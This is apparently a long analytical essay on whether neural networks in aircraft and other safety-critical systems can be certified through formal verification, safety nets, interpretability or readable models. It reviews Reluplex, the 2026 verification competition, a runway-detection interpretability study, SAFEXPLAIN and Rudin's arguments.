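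Suppose the limit were 1.15 instead. Splitting would expose the violation at (1, 0, 1), but testing random inputs would find a violation only about once in 4,800 tries. A run of 1,000 such tests would find no violation about 81% of the time.

Splitting required only two cases here because both undecided units depend on the same difference. In general, each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

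Linear bounds are a compromise between the two methods. If a unit's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these, x₁ and x₂ cancel, leaving h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, so y ≤ 1.2 without any splitting. Linear bounds are not always exact. In a slightly larger example from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, they put the minimum of one output at −17.4, although its true minimum is −16. This was still accurate enough to prove the desired property.

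Modern verifiers combine these ideas in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier computes quick bounds for the whole input set. If these are inconclusive, it splits the problem on one unit or one input range and computes new bounds for each part. It stops when it has proved every part safe or found a counterexample. Another complete approach gives each undecided unit a variable that is either 0 or 1, and passes the resulting equations to a general-purpose optimisation program.

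### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The best-known test case comes from ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. Its designers precompute the best advice for each situation and store it in a table. According to Christensen and colleagues, the raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table for ACAS Xu, the version for drones.

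A prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu used 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network has five inputs that describe the state of two aircraft and five outputs that each score one piece of advice. In 2017, Guy Katz and co-authors published Reluplex, a complete verifier designed for such networks, and applied it to ten safety properties of the system.

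Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving linear problems. It first allows violations of the ReLU equations, then repairs them one at a time. If repeated repairs to the same unit fail, it splits the problem into two cases, one for each state of the unit. Most units never need a split, which saves a great deal of computation. Even so, Ladner and colleagues report that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The competition still uses these networks. It checks four properties on all 45 and six others on one network each, for a total of 186 checks, each now limited to 116 seconds.

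Reluplex showed that engineers could prove useful facts about a network intended for an aircraft. Christensen and colleagues note, however, that such proofs cover only selected properties in bounded regions and do not show that the network always agrees with the table. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice in a situation that none of them covers.

### Safety nets

Engineers can also leave a network's mistakes in place and store corrections for them in a safety net, a small table that holds the correct advice for every input the network gets wrong. The system checks this table first and uses the network only if the input isn't there.

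Mathieu Damour and co-authors introduced the idea for ACAS Xu in 2021. They fixed the speeds of both aircraft and divided the remaining situations into 304,000 boxes. They then used verifiers, including Reluplex, to try to prove that the network agreed with the original table throughout each box. Any box without a proof went into the safety net.

Christensen and colleagues replaced these proofs with an exhaustive check. They used HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems that give horizontal and vertical advice, and trained the networks on every point of a grid of situations. They held out no test data because the networks only had to memorise a known table. They then ran each network on all its grid points and stored the points where its advice was wrong.

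| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

These percentages imply roughly 7,500 stored corrections for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. Together, the networks and corrections give the right advice at every grid point. With a less accurate network, the system would need a larger correction table but would be just as correct, and nobody has to understand how the networks work.

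The guarantee applies only to the grid points. HCAS has 41 values for each angle, or about one every nine degrees, and the system rounds a real situation to the nearest grid point. Christensen and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the advice for that point is also right for the real situation. The 2021 version did not have this gap because its boxes covered continuous regions.

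The memory saving is also less impressive than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X, a much larger system, would need. A plain array with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than either safety net. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB. A real saving would have to come at full scale, where they estimate about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of ACAS Xu.

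Safety nets also require a complete table of correct answers. ACAS X has one because its designers computed the advice before anyone trained a network, but no such table exists for pictures of runways.

### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP provides the broadest comparison of verifiers. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In July 2026 the competition had 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 instances in total.

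The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, by proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. A deliberately simple baseline, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without branch and bound, settled 1,551.

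These figures describe the competition's own problems. A problem set enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and whoever proposes a set also chooses its time limits. The 94% therefore does not estimate how often a manufacturer's verification problem would be solvable.

For a certifier, the errors matter as much as the successes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can tell that a claimed proof is wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some wrong proofs may therefore go unnoticed.

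To catch more of them, the 2026 competition included problems with known answers, such as logic puzzles that the organisers encoded as networks. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want every tool to write out its proofs. A certifier could then check a proof with a separate, much simpler program instead of having to trust the verifier.

### Scale

Critics object that verifiers handle only small networks or trivial properties. Kwiatkowska and Zhang acknowledge that the running time of complete methods can grow exponentially with network size. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of verifiers for collision avoidance, which concluded that no existing tool was both complete and scalable.

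Size alone no longer rules out a proof. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But for networks that process images, the input sets are usually tiny. In one group of problems, a robot's camera moves by as little as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees while the robot identifies an object. Another group uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, with a much smaller network in place of its main part and images reduced to 52 by 52 pixels.

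One reply is to train networks so that they are easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, a competition organiser, did this for classifiers of small colour photographs. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range, one network labelled 83.5% of the test photographs correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.0% would keep their correct label under any such change. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%, so the stronger guarantee came with much lower accuracy. Across the six networks he trained, about 5% of the checks still reached the 1,000-second limit.

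Another reply is to use proof only where the learned component has few inputs. The competition includes control tasks with two to six variables, in which the verifier must cover every state within the system's bounds, not just those near a few examples. Formal proof is a realistic requirement for components like these and for collision avoidance, but not yet for camera-based detectors. Proposals to prove properties of general-purpose AI systems are even more ambitious.

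### Properties nobody can write down

More computing power would not make it possible to prove that a network meets a requirement such as "detect every pedestrian". The proof would need a precise definition of the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody has one. A precise rule for deciding whether an image belongs to that set would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, which engineers could use instead of the network.

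Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. An engineer might take 10,000 photographs of pedestrians and prove that faint changes to the pixels never cause the system to miss a pedestrian in any of them. Each proof covers a vast number of images, but all of them are nearly identical to one photograph. A pedestrian in an unfamiliar coat or an unusual posture may not resemble any of the 10,000. The engineer has replaced a finite sample of images with a finite sample of small regions around those images, and the argument against relying on tests still applies.

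Seshia and colleagues accept that a specification for a learned component is hard to write, and "perhaps even impossible" if the task resembles a Turing test. They propose specifying the whole system instead. For example, the requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to state without mentioning pedestrians, images or the network.

This solves part of the problem, but the rest becomes a problem of modelling the environment. To prove that the car keeps its distance, engineers have to describe how pedestrians move and what the camera records when one steps into the road. Seshia and colleagues admit that it may be impossible even to list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. If engineers allow for every conceivable behaviour, the verifier reports many violations that could never happen.

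The competition includes one attempt to model camera images. Researchers trained an image generator to produce the view from a car, given the distance to the vehicle in front and some random numbers that control the surroundings, and connected it to the network under test. The combined network has only five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and "a vehicle between 10 and 20 metres ahead" can be expressed as a set of inputs that the verifier can check. The proof covers only scenes that the generator can produce, so someone still has to argue that these represent real roads.

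Seshia and colleagues also recommend that engineers identify the assumptions a proof depends on and have the system check them as it operates. Some are easy to check, such as a maximum speed for the car ahead. But if the proof assumes that the camera network reports every object within 50 metres, a monitor needs an independent way, such as radar, to detect objects the network misses.

Seshia and colleagues also expect that a learned component would be easier to model if its predictions came with explanations in a language that formal tools can process. Such an explanation would help engineers construct a proof but would not replace it. Few current explanations are in that form, although some researchers use verifiers to compute explanations with guarantees.

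### From the verified model to the deployed code

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the network, while an aircraft runs machine code on a particular processor. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers at almost every step. The order of the steps also matters, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round to different results. When Ladner and colleagues checked counterexamples, they found that an input very close to the limit could count as a violation in a verifier but not when they ran the network itself.

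Certifiers don't accept a proof about source code as a proof about machine code unless the translation has its own assurance. In conventional avionics, CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, can provide that assurance. A neural network goes through more translations. Engineers train it in one software framework, export it to an exchange format, generate C code from that and compile the code for the aircraft's processor.

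Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, propose a way to control the differences. Reproducing the trained model exactly, down to the last bit, would be very costly. They require instead that the deployed version still pass every check that the trained model passed. If f is the correct value, f₁ the trained model's output and f₂ the deployed code's output, then

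|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|.

The first term on the right is the model's own error, and the second is the error that deployment adds. Engineers can therefore calculate how much deployment error they can tolerate.

They tried this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error on the test data was 0.55 and its designers allowed 1.0, which left a margin of about 0.44. Other accuracy measures left smaller margins, down to 0.008. On 4,288 test samples, the code on an embedded processor never differed from the trained model by more than 0.0000007. Versions with less precise number formats failed in three cases, where they differed by 0.02 or more. A second network, which estimates the loads on an aircraft, also passed on the embedded processor.

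The same approach could extend a formal proof to the deployed code. In the example network, the proven maximum is 1.2 and the limit is 1.5, so the code's output could differ from the model's by up to 0.3 on any input and remain safe. If the limit were exactly 1.2, a single rounding error might push the output over it. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, can also account for rounding within the proof.

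But the margin has to hold for every input, and Valot and colleagues measured the difference only on test samples. A certifier who rejected testing as a basis for approving the network would also have to reject it as a basis for the margin. Valot and colleagues suggest that future research could prove the bound on the deployment error, or at least bound the probability of exceeding it.

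## The view that certification should rest on understanding the model

A proof covers only what someone has specified, and nobody can specify what every runway or pedestrian looks like. Some researchers therefore want certifiers to examine how a network arrives at its answers. Engineers have long relied on this kind of understanding. They can approve a bridge without testing it under every combination of traffic, wind and temperature because they know how the deck passes its load to the piers and how much stress the steel can bear, and the same mechanics apply to loads that nobody has tried.

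Such knowledge can have gaps. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State calculated the steady pressure of the wind, but not how a light, flexible deck would twist in it. The bridge collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour.

The other half of the claim is that a model can be right for the wrong reasons and will then fail when conditions change. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a well-known case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of written rules, including one that said asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real because doctors had sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment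 made them less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home instead.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. They then decided not to use their most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern along with others that nobody could see.

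### Explanation as structural inspection

Vinuesa and colleagues apply this reasoning to certifying models in science and engineering. They point out that when an aircraft fails, investigators can usually trace the failure back step by step, which also helps to settle who is liable. They want failures of learned models to be traceable in the same way, and propose a framework with three pillars.

The first is physics-grounded explainability, which checks explanations against conservation laws, stability properties and other established knowledge. Suppose a network predicts the lift on a wing. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, so an explanation that gives airspeed almost no influence points to a fault, even if the network's test errors are small.

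The second pillar is stress-testing, in which engineers would shift the operating conditions or push the model towards extreme events, and measure whether its explanations remain stable. Vinuesa and colleagues expect this to reveal some failures long before the usual performance scores do.

The third pillar uses explanations to estimate uncertainty. If a model gives similar answers for two similar inputs but the feature attributions differ greatly, engineers would take this as a sign that the model has learned little about that kind of input. They would first have to rule out instability in the attribution method.

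Regulators could then examine these records alongside the test results, which the programme keeps. Similarly, a structural inspector examines why a structure holds as well as its record of holding so far.

The programme remains a proposal. Vinuesa and colleagues do not describe a system certified in this way, or an experiment in which explanations revealed a problem before accuracy fell. The results they cite come mostly from scientific discovery and engineering design. In one case, researchers used SHAP to identify the structures that mattered most in a turbulent flow, then trained a controller to act on them. It reduced drag more than a controller trained to minimise drag directly. This is good evidence that attributions can pick out something physically real. But the researchers could check their success by measuring the drag, whereas a certifier who relies on an explanation to predict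 behaviour in untested conditions has nothing comparable to measure.

The first pillar also requires established theory, which engineers have for lift, heat and stress. The laws of perspective constrain where the corners of a runway can appear in a camera image, but no law determines which pixels show a pedestrian. A model's outputs can also be consistent with every known law and still be wrong.

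Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can create a false sense of understanding, and say researchers must validate them before anyone relies on them. They also consider the objection that nobody would need to understand a model that never failed, but dismiss such a model as utopian. That is fair, but the realistic alternative to understanding a model is to measure how often it fails and show that the rate is tolerable.

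### Looking inside a landing system

In similar work at a Stanford laboratory, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) examined the internal computations of a network that locates a runway in a camera image, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They read European aviation guidance as calling for evidence about how a model internally represents the situation, in addition to evidence about its inputs and outputs.

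They concede that a full account of a deep network is out of reach, so they test for two necessary conditions. The network should separate content, such as the geometry of the runway, from style, such as colour, haze and lighting, and its output should depend mainly on content.

The network's task is to find the four corners of a runway. A computer can work out the aircraft's position from these corners and the runway's known dimensions. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

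The network is a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and computes a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each patch. Here there are 256 patches, and each embedding has 384 numbers. For each corner, a small final stage called the head gives patch p a weight αₚ, with all the weights adding up to 1. The predicted position is the weighted average of the patch centres cₚ:

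predicted corner = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α₂₅₆c₂₅₆

The head has only about 1,500 adjustable parameters, too few to do much of the processing needed to find a runway. Valentin and colleagues therefore concentrated on the embeddings, where almost all of that processing must happen.

They started from DINOv2, a network pretrained on 142 million general images, and trained it further on LARDv2, a collection of runway images from the flight simulator X-Plane, from Google Earth Studio, and from ArcGIS and Bing Maps satellite imagery. They cropped every image so that the runway was in view, assuming that another component would find it first. The median error on the test images was 1.9 pixels, but the mean was 4.4 because the network did much worse on some difficult images, such as those where most of the runway was hidden.

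**The dictionary.** A single number in an embedding rarely has a clear meaning. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability assume instead that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of all the numbers. Valentin and colleagues therefore wrote each embedding z as a sum of directions, which they call atoms:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

There are 512 atoms d, but at most eight of the coefficients x may be nonzero for any one embedding. This restriction makes the dictionary sparse. They found the atoms with K-SVD, an algorithm that alternates between choosing up to eight atoms for each embedding and adjusting the atoms to reduce the remaining error. They fitted the dictionary to about 237,000 embeddings, and it accounted for more than 90% of the variation in a held-out batch.

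**Content and style.** The four image sources show the same task in different visual styles, so an atom that responds to the runway itself should be active about equally often in all four. For each atom, Valentin and colleagues divided the standard deviation of its four activation rates by their mean. An atom active in 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of patches would score 0.14. An atom active in 16%, 2%, 1% and 1% has the same mean but would score 1.27, which suggests that it responds to the visual style of the first source. The researchers classified the lower-scoring half of the atoms as content and the rest as style.

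Valentin and colleagues then displayed the image patches that most strongly activated a few of the atoms. The content atoms responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and the style atoms to textures and rendering artefacts. They describe this selection as "slightly curated", so it illustrates the classification but cannot show how often the classification is correct.

The paper measures how much the head relies on an atom by multiplying the strength of the head's response to the atom's direction by the atom's average activation. Content atoms received 82% of the total, with a standard deviation of about 5 points over five training runs. The abstract describes this as "almost all" of the weight, which somewhat overstates the result, since style atoms account for nearly a fifth.

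The 82% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Atoms that are active more often tend to score higher regardless of what the head does, and content atoms may be active more often. Repeating the calculation for a head with random weights would show how much of the 82% comes from how often the atoms are active, but the paper does not report this.

One comparison in the paper counts against the measure. Valentin and colleagues trained a second version of the network without pretraining. Its mean test error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the pretrained version, yet it placed 80% of its weight on content, which is statistically indistinguishable from the pretrained version's 82%. They acknowledge that reliance on content therefore cannot explain why one version did better. Reliance on content may still be necessary for a good model, but a certifier could not have used this score to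 choose between the two.

**The monitor.** Valentin and colleagues also built a runtime monitor, which checks whether the network has found enough familiar features in an image. If it hasn't, they call the image "out of model scope" and discard the prediction. The monitor averages the embeddings of the patches that the head relied on and finds which atoms are active in the result. With aⱼ equal to 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise, it computes

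probability that the image is in scope = σ(b + β₁a₁ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂),

where σ converts any number into a probability. The constant b cannot be positive and the weights β cannot be negative. By default the monitor therefore leans towards rejecting the image, and each active atom can only count in the image's favour. A penalty on the total weight reduces most of the β values to zero. In the version they highlight, only 34 of the 512 atoms remained, so a reviewer can read the entire rule.

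This monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, which means it would score a random image with a runway higher than a random image without one about 96% of the time. About 78% of the 34 selected atoms were content atoms. The other seven or so were style atoms, even though the monitor was meant to check for content.

The test was artificial because Valentin and colleagues made the out-of-scope images by cropping pictures so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The monitor's stated purpose is to catch a subtler failure, in which an image looks normal but the network misses the features it needs, and the test did not isolate such cases. A plain classifier trained to separate images with a runway from images without one might do as well, but the paper does not compare the monitor with such a classifier or with existing detectors of unusual inputs. An AUROC also does not measure the rate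 of missed failures at a particular threshold, which a certifier would need to relate the monitor to aviation's target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

The classification of atoms depends on the four sources differing in every respect that counts as style. Valentin and colleagues note that all four might share clear skies, in which case atoms that respond to clear skies would count as content. None of the sources is a camera on a landing aircraft. An atom that responds to mown grass beside the tarmac could also count as content, although a network that relied on grass might fail at a desert airport. A more direct test would be to switch off individual atoms and measure the effect on the output, which Valentin and colleagues leave to future work.

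They also don't show whether the same atoms reappear when someone retrains the network. The five training runs gave similar percentages, but two networks can both place 82% of their weight on content without sharing features. If the atoms change each time, a reviewer who approved one version would have to start again after every update. Finally, up to a tenth of the variation in the embeddings lies outside the dictionary, and the head can respond to that part too.

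Even so, the study gives a reviewer something specific to dispute. If the network placed most of its weight on style atoms, the reviewer would have good reason to reject it, whatever its test score. Passing is weaker evidence for accepting the network, because a network can meet both conditions and still be unsafe.

### What SAFEXPLAIN delivered

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project, tried to make understanding the model part of how companies develop whole systems. It ran for three years, until September 2025, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center led its six partners. At the launch, its coordinator Jaume Abella said the project would prepare the ground for certifying fully autonomous systems "of any type" that use deep learning (AI-on-Demand, *SAFEXPLAIN facilitates the safety certification of critical autonomous AI-based systems*, 2023).

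One result is a development procedure, SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024), which companies apply as an annex to their existing procedures for managing functional safety. It adds the steps that a learned component requires. *SAFEXPLAIN* (2025), by exida Development, one of the industrial partners, catalogues scenarios for cars, trains and aerospace that describe how a system should behave in particular situations.

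The partners also developed checks that operate alongside a model. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, published on the EU's research portal CORDIS and covering the project up to March 2024, describes three of them. The first looks for inputs unlike the training data, such as a dog in front of a system trained only to recognise people. The second looks for inputs that resemble the training data but on which the model is still unreliable. The third detects images that contain too little information, for example because objects overlap. BSC's *Safexplain* describes a further tool, which runs AI models redundantly and in varied forms so that a single hardware fault or wrong prediction is less likely to cause a failure.

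In mid-2025 the project presented its Core Demo, a small demonstration of how these parts fit together. HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025), which announced the demo, described its three examples as "toy examples". According to insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025), the AI in them influences decisions but doesn't make them alone. Such systems are much easier to certify than the fully autonomous ones Abella mentioned at the launch.

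The Italian company AIKO led the space case, in which a spacecraft uses a camera to approach another satellite. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes a live demonstration with sensor noise, delayed images and deliberate disturbances to the model. The diagnostics detected every anomaly the engineers introduced, and a safety module kept assessing whether docking was still feasible. AIKO does not report the number of anomalies or how often the diagnostics raised false alarms, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliable it is.

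AIKO calls this "explainable AI in action", but diagnostics made the detection, and the rest of the design consisted of redundancy and supervision. None of these requires anyone to understand how the model recognises a satellite. The project's publications have a similar emphasis. Of the 13 listed in CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, only the project overview has "explainable" in its title, and most of the others deal with redundancy, uncertainty, timing or attacks.

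The evidence of outside approval is also limited. SAFEXPLAIN planned an independent assessment by external certification experts, and CORDIS reports that "relevant entities in the domain" had judged the safety lifecycle positively. A favourable view of a development procedure could help future applicants, but it is much weaker evidence than a product certificate. SAFEXPLAIN's practical results support runtime monitoring at least as much as explanation.

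### Models that people can read

Some researchers think all of this is the wrong kind of understanding. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should use models that people can read from the start, such as short rule lists and scoring systems with a few whole-number points.

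Her main argument is a dilemma. Let f be the original model and e a simpler model offered as its explanation. If e(x) = f(x) for every input x, people can use e and discard f. If the two differ for some input, e describes f wrongly there. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user often can't tell which cases those are.

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, so agreement on outputs is not enough either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending for American courts. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might combine age and criminal history in a way the simple model could not represent, and that race is correlated with both. The program is secret, so outsiders cannot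 inspect it to settle the question.

The dilemma is strongest against explanations that claim to reproduce a model's behaviour and weaker against those that make a limited claim. "This network ignores colour" could be completely true of a network without predicting any of its outputs. A certifier often needs a limited claim like this. Valentin and colleagues make one when they say that most of the head's weight falls on content, and challenging them means testing that claim rather than objecting that it is incomplete. Rudin's argument does show that nobody should accept a readable approximation as a substitute for inspecting the model itself.

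In *Certifiable AI* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, makes the more radical argument that a deep neural network has no explanation in the scientific sense, because nobody can turn the interactions of millions of terms into a causal account. He thinks explainable AI researchers have redefined "explanation" to mean interpretation, which gives at best a subjective impression of how a model works.

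He proposes "certified AI" instead, in which developers specify, build and test a system so that it can qualify for certification. The design combines statistical learning with formal logic and an ontology, a precise description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. In an invented example, a system for approving car repair bills uses a learned component to recognise the words "front bumper" and a price. The ontology records that a bumper is a body part and that each body part has a maximum price. Logical rules then approve or reject the bill, and an inspector can check every rule.

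The design works well when the facts are easy to recognise and the reasoning over them is difficult, but in a landing system the recognition is difficult. An ontology can specify that a runway has two parallel edges and markings at each end, and a logical check can reject an output that contradicts this. The system still has to identify which pixels belong to an edge, and engineers usually train a neural network to do that. Landgrebe's method therefore reduces the part of the system that nobody can read, but does not remove it.

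### What readable models cost in accuracy

If a readable model were always as accurate as an opaque one, certifiers would have little reason to accept the opaque one. Vinuesa and colleagues are willing to give up some accuracy for a model that captures a mechanism. One of their examples is Kepler's elliptical orbits, which they describe as less accurate than Ptolemy's astronomy. But Kepler's planetary tables of 1627 were far more accurate than earlier ones, so the example better supports Rudin, who argues that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is often a myth.

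Her reasoning is that many different models usually perform almost equally well on the same data. If h* is the most accurate model available and ε is a small tolerance, these models form the set

{h : error(h) ≤ error(h*) + ε}.

Researchers call this the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A large set is likely to contain at least one model that people can understand.

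The evidence is good for tabular data, in which each input is a meaningful quantity such as age or blood pressure. Using records from Florida, Rudin and her co-authors found a rule list that predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses a questionnaire with more than 100 items. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

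Caruana and colleagues compared several models on the pneumonia problem. Their readable model adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus terms for some pairs of factors, so a doctor can see the effect of asthma and correct it. It reached an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. The readable model scored 0.783 on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and the best opaque model scored 0.784.

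*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison of seven additive models of this general type with seven other common models on 20 tabular datasets. It also finds no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. However, some readable models take much more effort to understand than others. A doctor can memorise a rule list with three conditions, but needs time to study dozens of curves.

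These results may be partly due to the outcomes being hard to predict. COMPAS and the rule list were each right only about two-thirds of the time. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, 2023) argues that noisy data tend to produce larger Rashomon sets, which makes a simple and accurate model more likely to exist. Whether someone will reoffend depends on many things that aren't in any record. The corners of a runway, by contrast, have a definite position in a clear image, so there is more accuracy to gain from a more complex model.

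Making image classifiers readable tends to reduce their accuracy somewhat. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) built a classifier in *This Looks Like That* that compares parts of a picture with stored examples, so it identifies a bird because the bird's head resembles that of a known bird. On 200 bird species, it was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network with the same underlying architecture, though it was more accurate with some architectures.

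In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues required a network to predict named concepts, such as wing colour, before it identified a bird's species. The error was 17.5% for an ordinary network, 19.9% for one that learned the concepts and the species together, and 24.0% for one that learned them separately. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, predicting concepts first did not reduce accuracy. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that concept scores can carry extra information unrelated to their labels. A small loss of accuracy may therefore mean that the concepts are less readable than they appear.

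These image models are also only partly readable, because a neural network still determines whether one bird's head resembles another or whether a wing is brown. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that such a model's measure of similarity could differ from people's, and that image compression could change it. In Rudin's terms, only the model's last step is its own explanation, so the earlier steps still need to be explained.

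Rudin suggested that nobody should deploy an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs equally well. This rule would fit tabular data well. For a component that combines a dozen sensor readings, a certifier could ask the manufacturer to report how the best readable model performed. But for a camera-based runway detector, the manufacturer could often reply that the readable model makes more errors and still contains a network that nobody can read.

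## The view that explanations help developers but do not certify

Engineers who can't interpret a network directly can still use explanations to look for faults in it. If a heatmap highlights the wrong part of an image, a developer has something to investigate, and if the heatmap is misleading, she loses an afternoon. A certifier who approves a product because its heatmaps look right takes a much bigger risk. One can therefore consistently value explanations as a debugging tool and reject them as certification evidence. Fresz and colleagues built their interview study around this distinction.

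### The interview study

The researchers looked for people who knew about both explainability and AI certification, and whose current projects or publications dealt with at least one of them. Few people qualified, so they approached candidates from their own professional networks. To limit cultural differences, they chose only people who came from Germany, Austria or Switzerland or lived there permanently. They held fifteen interviews over Microsoft Teams from January to March 2024, ten in German and five in English. They discarded two further interviews because the interviewees lacked expertise in one of the fields.

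They rated each person's expertise from 0 to 4. In explainability, a 2 meant that someone worked with AI and had experimented with explanation methods, and a 4 meant that they actively researched those methods. Five people scored 4, eight scored 3 and two scored 2. On a similar scale for certification, six scored 4, seven scored 3 and two scored 2. Only one person had the top score in both. If a 4 in certification also meant research, some of the six people who received it may never have approved or refused a product.

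The interviewers asked about each person's work, their use of explanations, the role of explanations in certification, and their hopes for the future. The analysis was inductive, with categories drawn from the transcripts. Two coders began with three transcripts, compared their work in a workshop and finalised the coding. They discussed ambiguous passages in a last workshop.

All 15 interviewees considered transparency or explainability important for safe AI, which is unsurprising given how the researchers chose them. But they said most development teams didn't use explanations routinely, partly because the benefit seemed too small to justify the cost, especially when an outside client was paying.

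People who had used explanations reported success in finding errors and checking whether a model's behaviour was plausible. Explanations also helped AI specialists and application experts discuss a model with each other. They worked less well for lay users and for processes that were too complex or poorly understood. This makes sense because an engineer can see that a pedestrian detector shouldn't depend on the sky, but may not know what a model of a poorly understood chemical process should depend on.

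Developers often chose whichever method was easiest to apply. Many used SHAP because it is free and simple to run, although the interviewees knew about published criticisms of it and doubted its reliability. Almost all of them also doubted that anyone can measure explainability. This is a serious obstacle to certification, because a standard can't set a minimum level of explainability if nobody can measure it.

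The interviewees disagreed about how much explanations could contribute to certification. Some expected a minor role, while others wanted explanations to be one piece of evidence among several. An appendix lists the impact each person expected: low for three, low to medium for three, medium for eight, and medium to high for one. The abstract calls the expected impact "limited", which is fair because nobody expected it to be high, but nine of the 15 expected at least a medium impact.

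In *AI Certification*, three of the researchers, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, later summarised this study together with one on documenting AI systems. They conclude that certifiers will rely mainly on examining how developers built a system. The methods the interviewees found most promising for certification, apart from spotting biases, were formal verification and systems with readable reasoning built in, such as neuro-symbolic models.

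The study collected opinions and did not test explanations in a certification. Interviewees from the researchers' own networks may share the researchers' views. Even a random sample of 15 would give only a rough estimate of how common each opinion is, since eight out of 15 is compatible with about 27% to 79% of the whole group. The interviews also took place two years before work such as the Stanford analysis of a landing system. The study appeared again at NeurIPS in 2025 with recommendations for policy makers and XAI developers, but these came from the same 15 interviews.

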